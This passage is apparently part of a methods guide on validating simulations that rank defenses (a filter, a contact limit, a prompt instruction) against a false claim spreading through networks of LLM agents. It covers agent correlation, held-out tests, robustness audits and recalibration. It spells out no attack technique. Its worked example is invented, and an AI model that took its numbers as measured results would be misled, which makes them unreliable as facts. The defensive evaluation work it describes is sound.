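The calculation so far treats the 200 exposures as independent. If agents tend to make the same choice, the data contain less information, and full runs will vary more than the simulation predicts.

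One test compares the variance of the total with the variance expected from independent choices. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applied this test to five models that judged the same software packages. The number of positive answers had a variance of 1.17, about 3.1 times the 0.38 expected from independent models, so the five were equivalent to roughly 5/3.1 = 1.6 independent ones. Some of this agreement must come from the packages themselves, because good judges should agree on obvious cases. The company can avoid this problem by giving several agents the same claim, repeating the trial many times, and looking for groups in which unusually many or few agents adopt it.

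Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a standard formula to convert correlated agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

Here *N* is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between pairs of agents. Suppose the 200 exposures came from 40 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.25 within each group. Each group then counts as 2.5 independent agents, and the whole sample as 100. The interval for R widens to 0.84–1.56, and the highest predicted share rises from 55 to 62 percent.

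The company should measure correlation in the mix of models it plans to use. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) studied a game in which players benefit from choosing the less popular side. The correlation was between 0.22 and 0.25 among two, three or six frontier agents in a group of 11, and near zero among weaker models. It was 0.16 when every agent was a frontier model.

Agents can also change over a long run. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had eight copies of a Qwen model discuss a budget for 30 rounds. Their answers to an unrelated personality test then shifted about 0.18 points per trait more than those of copies that received the same briefing but had no discussion. Copies that wrote privately for the same number of turns showed about three-quarters of this extra shift, so much of it may come from a long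 history rather than from talking to others.

In either case, an adoption rate measured on fresh agents may be wrong for agents in the middle of a job. The company can check by running some exposures on agents that have already worked for several rounds. Zheng and colleagues also recommend counting each interacting population as one observation, however many agents it contains, because its members share a history.

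### Freeze the simulation and predict

The company now fixes the rules, parameters and outcome, and records its predictions before any full run with a defense. Otherwise, it could keep adjusting the simulation until the ranking matched. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* follows this order and chooses all settings from runs without any rule under test. In the early runs, the program failed to carry out some agents' decisions to move house, and the researchers fixed this before measuring effects. Hut and Masoero likewise fitted their correction to customers' behavior before each marketing test began.

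The prediction should include its uncertainty. The company can draw each parameter many times from the range consistent with the trials and rank the defenses in every draw. In the example, the filter ranks above the limit in about 96 percent of draws, and the limit ranks above the instruction in about 99 percent. The company would record these percentages along with the range of predicted effect sizes.

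### Check against full runs that differ from the trials

The company should pair full runs like the small trials, using the same network, starting agents and claim with and without a defense. How many runs it needs depends on the question. In the contribution game, the researchers compared five rules in 268 configurations, each combining one of four LLMs with particular wordings. They then drew smaller samples to see how often these gave the same answers as the full set.

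The same rule ranked first in every sample of eight configurations. It was harder to judge correctly, for all five rules, whether the evidence supported the predicted effect. All five judgments were correct in 80.4 percent of samples of 40 configurations and 94.2 percent of samples of 268. The top rule was unusually easy to identify because it changed the outcome by 79 points, while no other rule changed it by more than 12. A company whose top two defenses have similar effects will probably need more runs.

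Researchers often fit a model to some runs and test it on others that differ only in their random seed. This tests little, because a model that has learned the average result of one setup will also match the next batch from that setup. Stronger tests hold out something that could make the rules fail:

| Held out | What a correct prediction supports |
|---|---|
| Random seeds only | The average result of one setup is stable |
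| A whole intervention | The rules can represent a defense whose full runs did not shape them |
| A network | The adoption rate carries over to other connections |
| A population size | Small runs can stand in for large ones |
| A model | The procedure works for more than one LLM |

Holding out an intervention means that none of its full runs may influence the simulation. The company can still measure the defense in single exposures, because those measurements supply the simulation's parameter for it. The company can also repeat the small trials on a new model before predicting that model's full runs.

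To test a simulation's ranking of interventions, it matters most to hold some interventions out of the calibration. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues warn that a model can reproduce a group's overall behavior and still be inadequate for designing interventions. Holding out networks matters as well, since the spread rate that Xie and colleagues fitted to a chain was 2.5 times the rate for a mesh.

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested predictions on held-out population sizes, using only LLM agents. They fitted a two-parameter formula to teams of two, three and five, then used it to predict how many independent agents teams of up to 30 would be equivalent to. The average error was at most 12 percent, compared with at least 31 percent for the next-best formula. Some of these predictions were easy because the number barely grew with team size. On difficult multiple-choice questions, for example, 30 debating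 agents were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

If the predictions fail, the cause may be a bad parameter value or a missing rule. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) proposes finding the best fit a model can achieve with any of its permitted settings before changing its structure. If even that fit is poor, the model needs a new rule, such as one for the damage a defense can do. The company would then need new held-out runs, because the old ones have influenced the design.

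### Compare with a cheap baseline

The small trials are enough to rank the defenses by how much each one changes a single agent's behavior. A simulation is worth building only if it produces a better ranking.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how the single-agent ranking can fail. In its experiments, LLM agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against either four simple scripted opponents or a copy of the same LLM. All agents had the same competitive personality, described in plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much GPT-5.2's cooperation rate changed when each of the other formats replaced plain prose.

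| Change from plain prose | Against scripted opponents | Against another LLM |
|---|---:|---:|
| To a table | 59 | 1 |
| To a bulleted list | 27 | 75 |

The table had the larger effect in the single-agent test, but the list had by far the larger effect when two LLMs played each other. The order also reversed for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two changes had almost equal effects in both tests. Although neither change is a defense, the results show that interaction can reverse a ranking.

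In the invented example, the filter changes a single agent's adoption rate by 12 points, the instruction by 3 and the limit by 0. The single-agent baseline therefore ranks the limit last, while the simulation ranks it second. Suppose full runs show that the filter reduces the share of affected agents by 30 points, the limit by 18 and the instruction by 9. Kendall's tau is then 1 for the simulation and 0.33 for the baseline. But top-choice regret is 0 for both, so a company that wanted only the best defense did not need the simulation.

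### Audit the choices that should not matter

A ranking may also depend on details of the real runs, such as how a prompt presents the same information. In the prisoner's dilemma between two copies of GPT-5.2, changing the personality description from prose to a bulleted list lowered cooperation from 98.2 to 23.0 percent. The wording also changed slightly, so the format may not be the whole cause.

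*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the change moved cooperation by 76 points in GPT-5.2 and about 1 point in DeepSeek-V3.2, so a check on one model can miss the problem. The paper argues that stronger claims need stronger audits, and that claims about interventions need the most testing. Since nobody can test every detail, it recommends testing those most likely to affect the claim, across a meaningful range of alternatives and several model families.

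Both papers use a checklist with five steps. Researchers state the claim, list the details to vary and whether each should matter, set a criterion for the claim's survival in advance, report the results, and limit the claim accordingly. There are four possible verdicts:

- Robust: the claim survives every change tested, with enough data to be sure.
- Scope-limited: it holds only under some meaningful conditions, such as certain networks.
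- Implementation-sensitive: an irrelevant detail, such as the format of a prompt, changes the conclusion.
- Inconclusive: the tests are too few or too imprecise.

The company's claim is that the filter ranks above the limit and the limit above the instruction, and it holds if both comparisons keep their order. The company could vary the format of messages, the order of tools and the wording of the false claim. The instruction needs particular attention because its effect can depend on its wording and its position in the prompt. In the contribution game, researchers used 26 different wordings to tell agents that they disliked ending up with less than others, and half of the wordings moved contributions in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Another rule, to contribute about as much as one expects from others, raised the contribution rate by 12 points when it came at the end of the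 prompt but only about 4 when it came near the beginning.

An audit may not hold after researchers revise a simulation. Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network with GPT-5.2 in both of their papers. In the earlier paper, showing agents more posts significantly increased the clustering of like-minded users, but making agents active more often did not. In the later paper, more frequent activity significantly increased clustering, but showing more posts did not. The setups may have differed in other ways, but someone relying on the earlier audit would have varied the wrong setting in the later simulation.

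### What to report

A report should give tau with an interval. Researchers can resample whole runs, keeping each pair together, and recalculate tau each time. With three defenses, tau can only be −1, −0.33, 0.33 or 1, so the interval will be coarse. If 85 percent of the resamples give 1 and the rest give 0.33, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.33 to 1, which includes the simple baseline's score.

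A calibration report should give regret in the units of the outcome and count doing nothing as one of the options, in case every defense is harmful. It should also give the intercept alongside the calibration slope. In the example, the simulation predicted reductions of 31, 31 and 17 points (the middle row of the earlier table), while the full runs gave 30, 18 and 9. The slope is about 1, but the intercept is about −9 because the simulation overstated all three effects. With so few defenses, a list of predicted and measured effects is more useful than the slope.

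The report should also cover failures, including crashed runs, unfinished tasks and defenses that made matters worse. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends reporting the variance, the worst result and the frequency of critical failures as well as the average. A defense that usually works but occasionally lets a claim reach every agent may be unacceptable even if it ranks first on average.

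### Which claims to make

The company can claim a ranking but not effect sizes if the order holds in nearly all parameter draws, in the held-out full runs and in the audit, while the predicted sizes are too uncertain or wrong. In the example, suppose 38 percent of agents were affected in the full runs without a defense and 20 percent with the limit, which is more than the 16 percent at the top of its predicted range. If the order also held in the audit, the company could choose the filter, but it should not use the simulation to promise that any network will stay below a safety threshold. A claim about size requires measured effects that fall within reasonably narrow predicted ranges for held-out defenses, networks and populations.

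The company should claim neither a ranking nor effect sizes if the order of the defenses changes with the prompt format, if the defenses rank differently in two halves of the real runs, or if the simulation's rules omit how an important defense works. It may still be able to choose a defense directly from the real runs. If the simulation's tau is no better than the simple baseline's, the ranking may still be useful, but the company has no evidence that the simulation improved it.

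### When to recalibrate

A new model, prompt, set of tools, network or server can change the parameters. Bounite and Iklassov found that the same model gave different results in as many as 116 of 397 cases when it ran on two servers with identical settings. The company should therefore record the exact version of the model and how it runs.

After such a change, the company can begin by repeating the 200 paired exposures. Suppose the new model adopts the claim only 15 percent of the time. With four contacts, R falls to 0.6, and the claim fades without any defense. The filter may still rank first, but it adds little. If the adoption rate stays at 30 percent but the filter now cuts it by only 20 percent, the limit ranks first. In either case, the company needs new predictions and at least a few new full runs. If the parameters barely change, a few full runs with the leading defense and the next-best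 one are still worthwhile, because single exposures cannot show a change in how the new agents influence each other.
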